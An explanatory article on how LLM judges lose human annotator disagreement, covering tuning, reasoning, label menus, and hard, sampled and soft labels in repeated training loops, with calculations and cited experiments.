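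In other stage-by-stage comparisons, the narrowing also starts early. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that responses to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a Llama model through fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of training on checkable answers, and found that first-token probabilities became more concentrated after every stage. By the end, confident factual errors were 13.7 times as common as in the base model. So a developer who left out preference training would still have a narrower judge than the base model.

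Yang and colleagues also found that a few words can produce much of the effect. They used an untuned 70-billion-parameter model to generate responses, but a small tuned model supplied the next word whenever the large model gave no option a high probability. Most of these insertions came near the start, and the large model's branching factor then dropped quickly without retraining. The researchers infer that base models already contain narrow, predictable continuations and that tuning steers responses into them.

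These before-and-after comparisons are good causal evidence about tuning as a whole, because each pair of models shares the same base. They are weaker evidence about the effects of particular data or training stages. Developers rarely disclose their tuning data, and the stages always run in the same order, so the effect of preference training without prior fine-tuning is unknown.

Greater spread seems to go with a closer match to people here, though it does not guarantee one. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behavior better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

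Raising the *temperature*, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities before it draws an answer, makes its verdicts less concentrated but adds doubt to every item, whether or not the item is ambiguous. At temperature T, the odds between two verdicts become the original odds raised to the power 1/T. A judge that splits the cancer question 95/5 would need a temperature of about 7.3 to return to 60/40. At that setting, an item on which it gave the correct verdict a 99.9% probability would come out at 72/28. Sato and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.3 and found less concentration, but correlation with human scores was best at the models' default settings.

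Changing the score range worked somewhat better. On the English grammar data, asking for scores from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 9 lowered kurtosis for all four tuned models and improved correlation with human scores for three. On English–German translation, the same change lowered kurtosis for three models and raised it for Qwen. Only the prompt changed, so the range clearly has a causal effect, but the best range differed by model and task, and the experiment did not measure whether the scores again reflected doubt about individual items.

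Asking a tuned model directly for the distribution of human answers works better than inferring it from the model's own verdicts. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes a model that answers a survey question itself from one that estimates how people would answer. On the second task, tuned models were generally more accurate than their base versions. Tuning therefore preserves much of a model's information about disagreement but makes it harder to see in the model's own verdicts.

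### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write an explanation before they choose a label. A developer can prompt an ordinary tuned model to do this, a technique called *chain of thought*. A developer can also use a reasoning model, which has learned to write long explanations through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each final answer, for example against the solution to a mathematics problem, and the model earns a reward if the answer is correct.

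*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared both with ordinary models that answered directly. It tested every combination of these three conditions, five model sizes, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of getting a distribution, 60 setups in all. The tasks were detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing the more helpful chatbot response, with three of the five datasets used for emotions.

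In their main comparisons, each model estimated the share of annotators who would apply a label. One metric is the average distance between that estimate and the true share, p. The other is the correlation between the human variance, p(1 − p), and the variance implied by the model's estimate. This correlation shows whether a model predicts more disagreement where annotators disagree more but, like entropy, it does not reflect which label most annotators chose.

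On items where at least a third of annotators dissented, the reasoning models came closer to the human share than the ordinary models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer in 62% of comparisons but had the better variance correlation in 40%. Chain of thought brought ordinary models closer to the human share in 70% of comparisons on divided items and 72% on random ones.

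Win rates don't show how large the differences were. These are the average distances on the divided items, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
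| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did worse than ordinary models using chain of thought on all five datasets, by 0.035 on average, but better than direct answers on four. With worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models did worst, averaging 0.264 against 0.243 for direct answers, and the advantage of chain of thought shrank to 0.004. The finding that RLVR-style reasoning hurts is therefore best supported when the comparison is with an ordinary model using chain of thought.

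All these distances are large for items whose minority share was always between a third and a half. A program that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 0.167, and every average in the table is worse than that. Because the true shares are near the middle, any change that pulls estimates toward the middle will look good on these items, which may explain part of the benefit of chain of thought. This effect can't easily explain the improvement on random items, many of which had near-unanimous labels.

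The evidence about chain of thought is causal because the same models answered with and without it, but the evidence about RLVR is closer to a correlation. Ni and colleagues matched models by size and base model, but only one of the five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through the reinforcement learning. The other four were smaller models trained to imitate its text. The smallest ordinary model, Tulu 3.1, also comes from a family whose training includes verifiable rewards. Differences in training data could explain some of the gap.

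Still, there are reasons to expect RLVR to have this effect. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's lines of reasoning on a fixed prompt grew more alike as training went on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of one model family on mathematics, argues that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the correct answer is present but less common. On a contested item, the minority judgment is by definition the less common answer. Neither study tested human labels, so applying their results to an AI judge is an inference.

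Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's output took account of annotators' different backgrounds. Both models had the same prompt, which included an instruction to consider cultural and social context. Longer reasoning rarely produced a significant improvement in the reasoning models.

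Chain of thought has the opposite effect when a model gives its own verdict instead of estimating other people's labels. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probabilities that LLM judges assigned to each possible score or choice with and without a short explanation first. The explanation narrowed the distribution in all 12 comparisons they report. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it scored responses one at a time, and from 0.065 to 0.002 when it chose between two responses.

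Tuned models probably concentrate on one verdict because the explanation they write first largely determines it. Suppose a judge would begin its explanation of the cancer question with the patient's right to know 60% of the time and with the risk of distress 40% of the time, and that either opening leads to a matching verdict with 99% probability. Over many explanations, its verdicts split about 60/40, but after any single explanation the probabilities are 99/1 in favor of the verdict that matches the opening. Wang and colleagues used only the most probable explanation, so their experiment shows the distribution after a single explanation. Even a developer who records the judge's probabilities at that point stores a 99/1 label and loses the 60/40 split that existed before the judge began writing.

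This is clear causal evidence because only the prompt changed, and the change is easy to undo. Removing the explanation restored the spread in every case. It also usually improved accuracy when judges scored responses instead of ranking them, but often reduced accuracy when small models had to rank two responses directly. Sampling many explanations should also recover the split in the cancer example, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

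For judges that already reason, how the question is asked matters more than how much they reason. Ni and colleagues found that asking a judge what share of people would choose each label matched human judgments on divided items more closely than sampling ten verdicts in 98.3% of comparisons. The comparison slightly favored asking for the share, because the sampling prompt asked for the *most likely* human label. A model that correctly estimates a 60/40 split should give the majority label all ten times.

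### The label menu

The available labels can also cause a judge to lose minority judgments. Many annotation schemes include a label for doubtful cases, such as "Other" or "Neutral". In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) studied these labels in a collection of more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labeled comments by topic, sentiment, and whether they were hateful or sarcastic. Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose "Other", "Neutral" and "No" whenever a comment was unclear.

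People labeled 500 of the comments under the same guidelines. The counts show how often they and each model used four of the labels:

| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other (topic) | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Neutral (sentiment) | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

Three of the models used the fallback labels far more than people did and found very little hate or sarcasm. People marked 46 comments as hateful, while the four models marked an average of 14, so on average the models missed at least 70% of the comments people considered hateful. For sarcasm, they missed at least 61%. Pramanik and colleagues report miss rates of 79% for hate and 75% for sarcasm, which are higher than these counts can establish. The models also assigned fewer comments to rarer topics. For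 example, people assigned 20 comments to technology, while ChatGPT and Grok assigned two each.

A fallback label such as "Neutral" can erase human judgments even when the model shows no sign of overconfidence. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a comment negative and 40 call it positive, while a model judge gives 70% to "Neutral" and 15% to each of the other two labels. The judge's label entropy is 1.18 bits, higher than the 0.97 bits among people, so a check for excessive certainty would not flag it. Yet a dataset that stores only the most probable label would record "Neutral", which nobody chose, and lose both the majority and minority judgments. Many of the "Hard to Say" labels in the legal study by Zheng and colleagues fit this pattern.

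Yes/no questions make the loss harder to trace. Under the Bengali guidelines, annotators answered "No" both when a comment was not hateful and when they could not tell. Readers of the finished dataset see a firm negative in both cases. "Neutral" likewise covered both comments without sentiment and comments whose sentiment was unclear.

Pramanik and colleagues attribute the collapse to the instructions, but their experiment can't establish that because they never ran the models without the default rule. The people who labeled the 500 comments had the same rule but used the fallback labels less often than three of the models did. The models' prompt had one extra line, "Prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate", which might account for part of the difference. Safety training may also make some models avoid the label "hateful", as the researchers suggest.

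Claude's results complicate any simple explanation. Claude had the same rule and prompt as the other models, but it used "Other" and "Neutral" less than people did and labeled 231 comments negative, compared with 90 for people. The instructions therefore did not affect every model alike. Claude labeled 33 comments sarcastic, close to the human count of 35, but similar totals don't show that it picked the same comments.

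It is unclear whether a different set of labels would bring back the lost ones in this case. The score-range experiment by Sato and colleagues shows that the available options can change a judge's distribution, but it used numbers rather than categories. Pramanik and colleagues propose a separate label for uncertainty as future work. This label would at least distinguish "not hateful" from "can't tell" and mark the comments that need a human reader, but it would not record whether people leaned toward "hateful" or "not hateful" on those comments.

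## What hard, sampled and soft labels do over repeated rounds

A judge may still give some probability to both verdicts on a divided item. How the developer records these probabilities determines whether the less common verdict reaches the next model. An *argmax label* contains only the judge's most probable verdict. A *sampled label* is one verdict drawn at random according to the judge's probabilities, and a *soft label* keeps the probabilities. Argmax and sampled labels are both *hard labels*, because each contains a single verdict.

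The illustrative calculations below apply each rule to the cancer question over repeated rounds. They assume that the first judge gives "blunt" 60% and "cautious" 40%, exactly like the annotators, and that each new model learns the shares in its labels exactly and then becomes the next judge.

### Argmax labels

With argmax labels, the cautious answer disappears in one round. The judge's most probable verdict is "blunt", so every label is "blunt" no matter how often the developer asks, and the next model learns a 100/0 split.

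This result doesn't depend much on how exactly the next model learns the labels. If it learned only a 90/10 split, its argmax labels would still all be "blunt". Argmax labels depend only on which verdict is more probable, so a tiny difference between judges can reverse the outcome. A judge at 51/49 produces only "blunt" labels, while one at 49/51 produces only "cautious" ones. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) describes the same jump in models that publish text. Always choosing the most probable continuation can change the output abruptly near a tie, while softer rules change it gradually.

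The loss is slower if developers relabel only part of the data. Suppose they replace a random fraction a of the labels each round. The judge turns every "cautious" label in that fraction into "blunt" and leaves the "blunt" ones as they were, so after t rounds the cautious share is

0.4 × (1 − a)^t

With a = 0.2, the share falls from 40% to 32%, 26%, 20%, 16% and, after five rounds, 13%.

Developers can also add labels without replacing any. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a dataset that grows each round by m human labels and k model labels. In its example, the dataset contains photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with no visible difference between the two. The most accurate classifier labels every new photograph "nurse", while one that samples its labels calls a random two thirds "nurse" and so keeps the original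 ratio. If each round added equal numbers of argmax and new human labels for the cancer question, the cautious share of the data would fall toward 20% instead of zero, and all the cautious labels would come from people.

### Sampled labels and drift

Sampled labels keep each answer's share the same on average. If the next model learns from n labels for the item, each with a probability p of being "blunt", the share of "blunt" labels, p′, has an expected value of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

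But the share in any one round will usually differ from p. With n = 20, its standard deviation is 11 percentage points, so a first round could easily produce 50/50 or 70/30, and there is a 13% chance that "cautious" becomes the majority. The next judge starts from that split. Nothing moves later rounds back toward 60/40, so the random errors accumulate.

Population geneticists call this *drift*. Their standard model of it is the Wright–Fisher model, in which a population of fixed size produces each generation by random draws from the last. As *Population genetics* (2024) explains, one genetic variant eventually takes over, but this takes longer in larger populations.

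The quantity that shrinks steadily is the expected value of p(1 − p), which is half the Gini impurity. It equals 0.24 for a 60/40 item and zero for a unanimous one. Because the average of p′² is p² plus the variance,

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

After t rounds, the factor is (1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 20, the expected value falls 5% each round and halves in about 14 rounds.

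*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same rule for any number of possible answers. It also proves that eventually only one answer remains, and that each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share. If 100 separate items all began at 60/40 between "blunt" and "cautious", about 60 would end up entirely "blunt" and about 40 entirely "cautious". The totals across the dataset would still be close to 60/40, so a developer who checked only those would see almost no change, even though no item had any disagreement left.

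Drift can occur even when training doesn't reward common answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reports an experiment that gave every sampled answer a reward of −1, so training lowered the probability of whatever the model produced. Common answers received more penalties, which should have evened out the distribution. Entropy did often rise, but the rare decreases were large enough that it fell on average, as the paper's theorem predicts for any random updates that average to zero.

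The time until one answer takes over is harder to calculate. For the 60/40 item with n = 20, Seddik and colleagues' bounds put the expected time between 19 and 183 rounds. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, gives a time proportional to n multiplied by the starting entropy. A standard approximation from population genetics supplies the constant of proportionality, giving about 27 rounds for this item.

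Researchers disagree about whether this happens fast enough to matter. *Position* argues that, if this simple model is taken at face value, real datasets are so large that total collapse poses "virtually no present threat". *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) also finds that forgetting is slow. An answer that appears c times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−c/k) chance of surviving k rounds. Over ten rounds, the guaranteed chance is 99% for an answer that appears 50 times, but only 39% for one that appears five times.

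Seddik and colleagues point out that n is the number of examples that share a context, not the total in the dataset. When a dataset covers many contexts, each has few examples and collapses quickly. The number per context seems more relevant to preference data, since a dataset of a million comparisons may have only one label for each comparison.

Partial relabeling slows drift much more than it slows the loss from argmax labels. Riis shows that if a round replaces a fraction a of the labels with M new samples, and the remaining labels keep their split exactly, the variance is a²p(1 − p)/M. Replacing 4 of 20 labels each round makes the expected p(1 − p) fall by 1% a round, so it halves in about 69 rounds. With argmax labels, the same rate of relabeling removes two thirds of the cautious share in five rounds.

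Fresh human labels also have different effects under sampled and argmax labeling. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) measures diversity as the chance that two random draws differ, and finds that the number of fresh human samples, rather than their share of the data, limits drift. One per round keeps about two thirds of the original diversity and ten keep about 95%, however many samples come from the model. With argmax labels, the human share matters instead. If each round combined ten human labels with 200 argmax labels, cautious labels would make up only about 2% of the total.

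### Soft labels and repeated sharpening

Soft labels remove the random draw. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains why repeated labeling then need not lose any information. When a model trains on another model's probabilities with the usual log-loss, its expected loss is the entropy of those probabilities plus a term for the mismatch between the two models. Training can reduce only the mismatch, which is zero when the new model copies the old one exactly. If each new model does so, a 60/40 item stays at 60/40 for any number of rounds.

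This preserves human disagreement only if the first judge is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match the human reference distribution. If the first judge gives 70/30 when the human split is different, later models will copy 70/30, so the loss happens only once, at the first judge.

Human labels can correct that error. If a fifth of each round's training distribution comes from the annotators, the ten-point error shrinks by a fifth each round, to about three points after five rounds. The same paper shows that the model will still converge on the human distribution if the human fraction declines from a half to a third to a quarter and so on.

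The outcome changes if every round sharpens the labels slightly. A simple model multiplies the majority answer's *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same factor each round. The log-odds of a 60/40 split are 0.405. With a factor of 1.5, they rise to 0.608 and then 0.912 in the first two rounds, and the majority share grows from 60% to 65%, 71%, 80%, 89% and 96% over five rounds. The cautious answer loses five percentage points in the first round, which a developer might dismiss as a small calibration error, but by the fifth round its share has fallen from 40% to 4%.

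If every judge roughly doubled the log-odds, as the one in the opening example did, the majority share would reach 85% in the second round and 98% in the third.

Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 is the same as sampling at a temperature of two thirds. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove what happens when a model repeatedly learns from its own output at a fixed temperature other than 1. Unless enough outside data enters each round, the model's distribution eventually either concentrates on a few outputs or spreads evenly over many.

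Preventing collapse can require a large share of outside labels. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) studies a similar process in which a fraction β of each round's distribution is spread evenly over all answers. The threshold for collapse is a sharpening factor of 1/(1 − β), so at a factor of 1.5, about a third of the distribution must come from outside to avoid collapse. Outside labels with a 60/40 split would keep the cautious share from disappearing, but it could still shrink a lot. It would settle near 12% if outside labels made up a fifth of each round's labels, and near 33% if they made up half.

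More labels slow drift but do not reduce sharpening. A million soft labels with the same sharpening factor would produce the same sequence as one. Sharpening also acts in a consistent direction, so it changes the dataset's totals as well as individual items.

This table shows the cautious share under each rule:

| Round | Argmax, all data relabeled | Argmax, a fifth relabeled | Sampled, expected share | Soft, calibrated | Soft, log-odds × 1.5 |
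|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 0% | 32% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 0% | 26% | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 16% | 40% | 40% | 11% |
| 5 | 0% | 13% | 40% | 40% | 4% |

The sampled and soft columns both stay at 40%, but the sampled figure is an average over many items whose values drift up or down, while every item in the soft column keeps its starting value.

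### Why similar items pool their labels

A model uses the same weights for every item, so labels for one item also affect its answers to similar items. The n in the drift formula is therefore the number of labels that inform the model's estimate for an item, including some that belong to other items. If the model learned each item separately, one sampled label per item would end all disagreement in the first round, since 1 − 1/n is zero when n = 1.

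Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, derive this pooling for a simplified classifier in which each new model trains on the last one's soft labels. They assume that items of the same true class have similar features. After t rounds, the model's output for an item is a weighted mix of three things:

- the item's own original label, with weight u^t
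- the average label of the items in its class, with weight v^t − u^t
- an even split over all classes, with weight 1 − v^t

Here u is smaller than v, and both are below 1. An item's own label therefore fades first, and the average of its neighbors' labels replaces it. After many more rounds that average fades too, and the output approaches an even split.

Suppose a model treats 100 questions about survival times as nearly the same. On 95 of them, everyone prefers the blunt response. On the other five, the writer mentions severe panic attacks, and everyone prefers the cautious one. If u is 0.5 and v is close enough to 1 to ignore the even split, the model's cautious share for those five questions falls from 100% to 53% after one round, 29% after two and 8% after five. The average over all 100 questions stays at 5% throughout. By then the model has almost stopped treating the five questions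 differently, even though no one has drawn a random label or sharpened anything. In the image labels that Jeong and Chung study, such an exception is usually a mistake, and a few rounds of averaging can correct it.

Pooling can slow drift in sampled labels considerably by making 20 similar questions with one label each act like a single question with 20 labels. But the questions then drift together, so if the cautious answer disappears, it disappears from all 20.

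Rare views are the most likely to disappear when labels are sampled. According to Riis, an answer with share p has a (1 − p)^M chance of being missing from M sampled labels. In a pool of 20 labels, a 40% answer has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of being missing after one round, while a 5% answer has a 36% chance. Once a model has learned a share of zero for an answer, sampling from the model can't bring that answer back. A community that makes up 5% of the annotators could lose its view this way, even though no step favored the majority.

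A larger pool would make that view less likely to disappear by chance. With 1,000 labels, a 5% answer would almost never go missing in a single round. But the pool would probably include questions that differ in ways that matter to people, and averaging over them would obscure exceptions like the five questions above.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations began with a judge whose most probable verdict matched the annotators' majority, but a judge can also favor the minority answer. Suppose most annotators prefer "blunt", but the judge gives it 40% and "cautious" 60%. Argmax labels then erase "blunt" in one round. Sampled labels give it a 40% chance of surviving, and sharpening by a factor of 1.5 reduces it to 4% in five rounds. Label entropy would not reveal the mistake. The rules tend to remove the judge's minority answer, whether or not it is also the minority answer among people.

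Labels described as sampled can actually be argmax labels. Many systems sample with a *top-p* setting, which discards the least likely options once the more likely ones add up to a probability of at least p. With top-p at 0.95, a judge that gives one verdict a 96% probability and the other 4% always returns the first.

A soft label can also act like a hard one when the judge writes an explanation before giving its verdict, because the explanation largely determines the verdict. The soft label then acts almost like a sampled label if the developer samples the explanation, and almost like an argmax label if the developer uses the most probable explanation.

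Training may not reproduce the labels' shares exactly. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that training on exact samples from a model's own distribution produces an expected update of zero. In their loop, a small model trained repeatedly on its own answers to questions and kept only about 80% of its entropy each round. They traced most of this loss to training on each answer twice and the rest to top-p sampling. When they removed both causes in a single run, entropy stayed flat. Drift may still have been present but too slow to show over so few rounds.

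Trained networks can lose diversity more slowly or faster than drift predicts. When Gilestro ran them through a similar loop, two that generated sequences spread probability onto items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly, while an image model concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster.

Small copying errors also accumulate, though a steady supply of human labels limits the total. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if a model's labels differ from the shares in its training data by at most δ, the total error never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, where m is the number of human labels and k is the number of model labels. If δ is two percentage points and there are nine model labels for every human label, the limit is 20 points.

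A model may also lean toward one answer before it sees any labels. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares self-training to *iterated learning*, in which each learner teaches the next, and describes a proof that under certain conditions repeated rounds steadily amplify the learner's prior biases. For the cancer question, suppose the model's leaning toward caution has the same effect as adding five "cautious" labels to the 20 sampled ones. Even though the first judge was perfectly calibrated, the expected blunt share then falls by a fifth each round, from 60% to 48% after one round and 20% after five.

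The same mechanism can prevent collapse. Priors and regularization pull a model toward certain settings during training, and *Lost in Retraining* (2025) finds that they may keep a distribution from collapsing even when the model generates unlimited data for itself. If they pull toward an even split, both answers survive, but their shares then depend on the training method as well as on people's preferences.

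Finally, n can grow from round to round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes repeated training as a random walk whose steps get smaller as the sample grows. If the developer of the cancer dataset started with 20 sampled labels and doubled the number each round, the expected p(1 − p) would never fall below about 90% of its starting value. Xu and colleagues show that the sample must grow faster if the estimate is biased. In their example, the bias shrinks as the sample grows. It does not shrink when a judge sharpens by a fixed factor or a training method optimizes for high reward, so collecting more labels from the same judge would not remove the effect.

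## Experiments with hard, sampled and soft labels

The calculations for the cancer question assumed that each model copies the shares in its labels exactly. Real networks don't, and experiments show how much that matters. Taori and Hashimoto, and later Apple researchers working on speech recognition, repeatedly trained models on labels that models had generated. The other experiments cover a single round of training or compare judges' verdicts without training anything. None of these experiments followed a disputed preference between two responses through several generations, so each tests only part of the loop.

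### A loop with human and model labels

Taori and Hashimoto's 2022 study begins with an example in which some people tag their photos by hand and others accept a model's tags. A developer then trains an updated model on both kinds of tags, and that model tags more photos. In the formal version, the first model trains only on human labels. Each round adds m human labels and k model labels, and the next model trains from scratch on all the data collected so far.

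The researchers follow one statistic through the rounds, such as the share of "nurse" labels. They call a training method *consistently calibrated* with error δ if the statistic in a new model's labels is, on average, within δ of the statistic in its training data. This must hold for any set of labels on the same photographs, because the labels change each round.

In the example of the healthcare workers, two thirds of whom are nurses, the classifier that labels everyone "nurse" has an error of 33 percentage points, while the one that samples its labels has an error of zero.

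The limit on how far such errors can build up, mentioned earlier, follows in a few steps. Suppose the "nurse" share in the training data is already too high by b. The next model's labels are then too high by at most b + δ. The new human labels have no such excess, so the average excess in the next batch is at most

k/(m + k) × (b + δ)

The data can get worse only while this is larger than b, and the two are equal when b = kδ/m. The model adds its own error to that, so its labels never differ from the human ones by more than

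δ + kδ/m = δ(m + k)/m

The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 5δ with four model labels for every human label. With no human labels, there is no limit. The result holds for any number of rounds, as long as δ doesn't grow with the dataset.

But the statistic is an average over many items, so it can stay the same while individual items lose all their disagreement, as with drift.

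### Results over many rounds

The first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic photographs in ten classes. Taori and Hashimoto rebalanced it so that half the images were dogs. The classifier started with 50,000 labels and gained 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of images it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

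Accuracy improved at the same time, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. The growth also helped keep the loop stable. The dog share rose more when the researchers trained each new model on only 50,000 of the accumulated labels.

The second experiment was much less stable. It used imSitu, a dataset for which a model names the activity in a photograph and labels the people and objects involved. The researchers looked at activities, such as cooking, for which 60% to 80% of the human labels were "female", with an average of 70%. After 16 rounds, 97% of the models' own labels were "female" when they supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% were when they supplied half.

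Most of that increase came before any feedback, since the first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" 90% of the time. Feedback then reduced the share of other predictions from 10% to 3% or 5%. Extra human labels made little difference, even in the version with equal shares, where 60,000 of the 100,000 training labels were human by the last round. A method that turns 70% into 90% the first time it trains can do so again every time. With δ at 20 points, the theorem gives no protection, because even its lower limit of 2δ, or 40 points, would allow a share of 110%.

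The opposite happened for activities with a male majority. Where 20% to 40% of the human labels were female, the female share of the models' labels fell below 10%. A count over all the photographs could therefore miss much of the change, because the two shifts partly cancel out.

In the third experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, completed half-sentences taken from the web, and it had written most of the new training text in each round itself. One version used top-p sampling at 0.9, and the other used *beam search*, which looks for the most probable completion and is therefore closer to an argmax label. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a measure of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search increase exceeded the theoretical limit that the researchers had calculated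 from the first model's error, evidently because that error was too low an estimate of δ for later rounds.

Toxicity moved in the other direction. About 23% of the original text was toxic, but only 14.5% of the first models' completions were. With sampling, the figure ended where it started, while with beam search it fell to 11.5%. The drop may be welcome, but it happened by the same process. The first models underproduced a less common kind of text, and later models learned from their output.

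### Why some argmax classifiers behave like samplers

The dog classifier always returned its most probable class, yet the dog share barely changed. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with *distributional generalization*, a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal about classifiers trained until they fit every label in their data, including labels that no general rule would predict.

In a simplified version of the healthcare example, a classifier has memorized 60 photographs labeled "nurse" and 30 labeled "doctor", and gives each new photograph the label of the one it most resembles. If the resemblance comes from details unrelated to the person's job, such as the lighting or the color of a wall, the classifier will label about two thirds of new photographs "nurse" and one third "doctor". It always gives the same photograph the same label, but across many photographs its labels have the same ratio as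 the training data.

The conjecture applies only to groups of items that the classifier can recognize as groups. Taori and Hashimoto also note that developers often stop training language models before they fit every example, and nobody had shown that the conjecture holds for such models. To test the idea, they trained GPT-2 for five times as long. With beam search, the final number of quotation marks per completion fell from 5.7 to 0.8, close to the 0.6 with sampling.

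This was good evidence for the explanation, but the change was an unattractive remedy. The model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 32 to 599. The share of five-word sequences in its output that also appeared in its training data rose from 11% to about 25%.

In an AI judge, this kind of stability could preserve the overall split between labels but not the disagreement over each question. A judge that had memorized its training labels might call 60 of 100 similar questions "blunt" and 40 "cautious", but it would give each question one fixed verdict. A judge that had learned only the general tendency would probably call all 100 "blunt".

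### Self-labeling in speech recognition

Speech recognition is a harder test because the labels can change throughout training. In *continuous pseudo-labeling*, a model that is still being trained transcribes recordings that have no human transcript and learns from its own transcriptions. The process sometimes collapses when the model begins to produce blanks, learns from them, and soon returns empty transcripts for everything.

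In *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) sampled the model's transcriptions instead of taking the most probable ones. They had 10 or 100 hours of transcribed speech and many more hours without transcripts. Six of 24 runs collapsed when they used the most probable transcriptions or sampled at a temperature so low that it made almost no difference. None of 24 collapsed when they sampled at a temperature of 1, either throughout training or only at the start. They suggest that random variation keeps the labels' entropy from falling to zero.

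Sampling did not always prevent collapse. When the researchers gave the model's own transcriptions five times as much weight, they had to combine sampling with a second measure, replacing stored recordings more often if the model had changed its transcription of them. Neither measure prevented collapse by itself.

Constant sampling also added errors, raising the word error rate from 21.4% to 31.2% in one setting with 10 hours of transcribed speech. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 during training brought the rate down to 20.1% and kept the runs stable. This suits speech because a recording usually has one correct transcript and unlikely words are mostly mistakes. On a contested preference, the same schedule would end with nearly argmax labels and remove the minority answer.

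Soft labels did worse than hard labels in *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues, 2022), the opposite of what the cancer calculation would suggest. The researchers expected a model's full probabilities to be more useful than a single transcription, but the probability of a blank grew until it dominated the others. With 100 hours of transcribed speech, they could stabilize training by replacing the labels much more slowly, but the error rate on difficult recordings was then 9.5%, compared with 8.2% for the best hard-label setting. With 10 hours, they could not train on soft labels alone.

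The collapse occurred only when the labels kept changing with the model. Training was stable when a fixed teacher supplied the soft labels, and a relabeling round with a fixed judge is closer to this case. A model that grades itself at every update, as in DeepSeek-V4, is closer to the unstable case.

Likhomanenko and colleagues suspect that soft labels failed because they treated each short slice of audio separately, while a hard transcription had to make sense as a sequence. A preference label is a single choice rather than a sequence, so the comparison with speech recognition may not extend much further.

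### Training once on human votes

Experiments with human votes show more directly whether a model learns how divided people are about an item, although they cover only one round. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people had labeled. One classifier learned from each image's majority label, and another learned from the share of votes each label received. A third learned from one label per image, redrawn from the votes in each *epoch* (pass through the training data).

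| Training label | Loss against human shares (lower is better) | Correlation with human entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 0.29 | 85.7% |
| Sampled each epoch | 0.505 | 0.39 | 87.0% |
| Soft | 0.510 | 0.39 | 86.9% |

Sampled and soft labels predicted the human shares about equally well, and both did much better than the majority vote. They improved accuracy by only about one point, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would have missed most of the benefit.

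There is a simple reason why the two methods agree. If p is the human distribution and q the model's, the average loss over sampled labels is exactly the loss on the soft label:

E[−log q_y] = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

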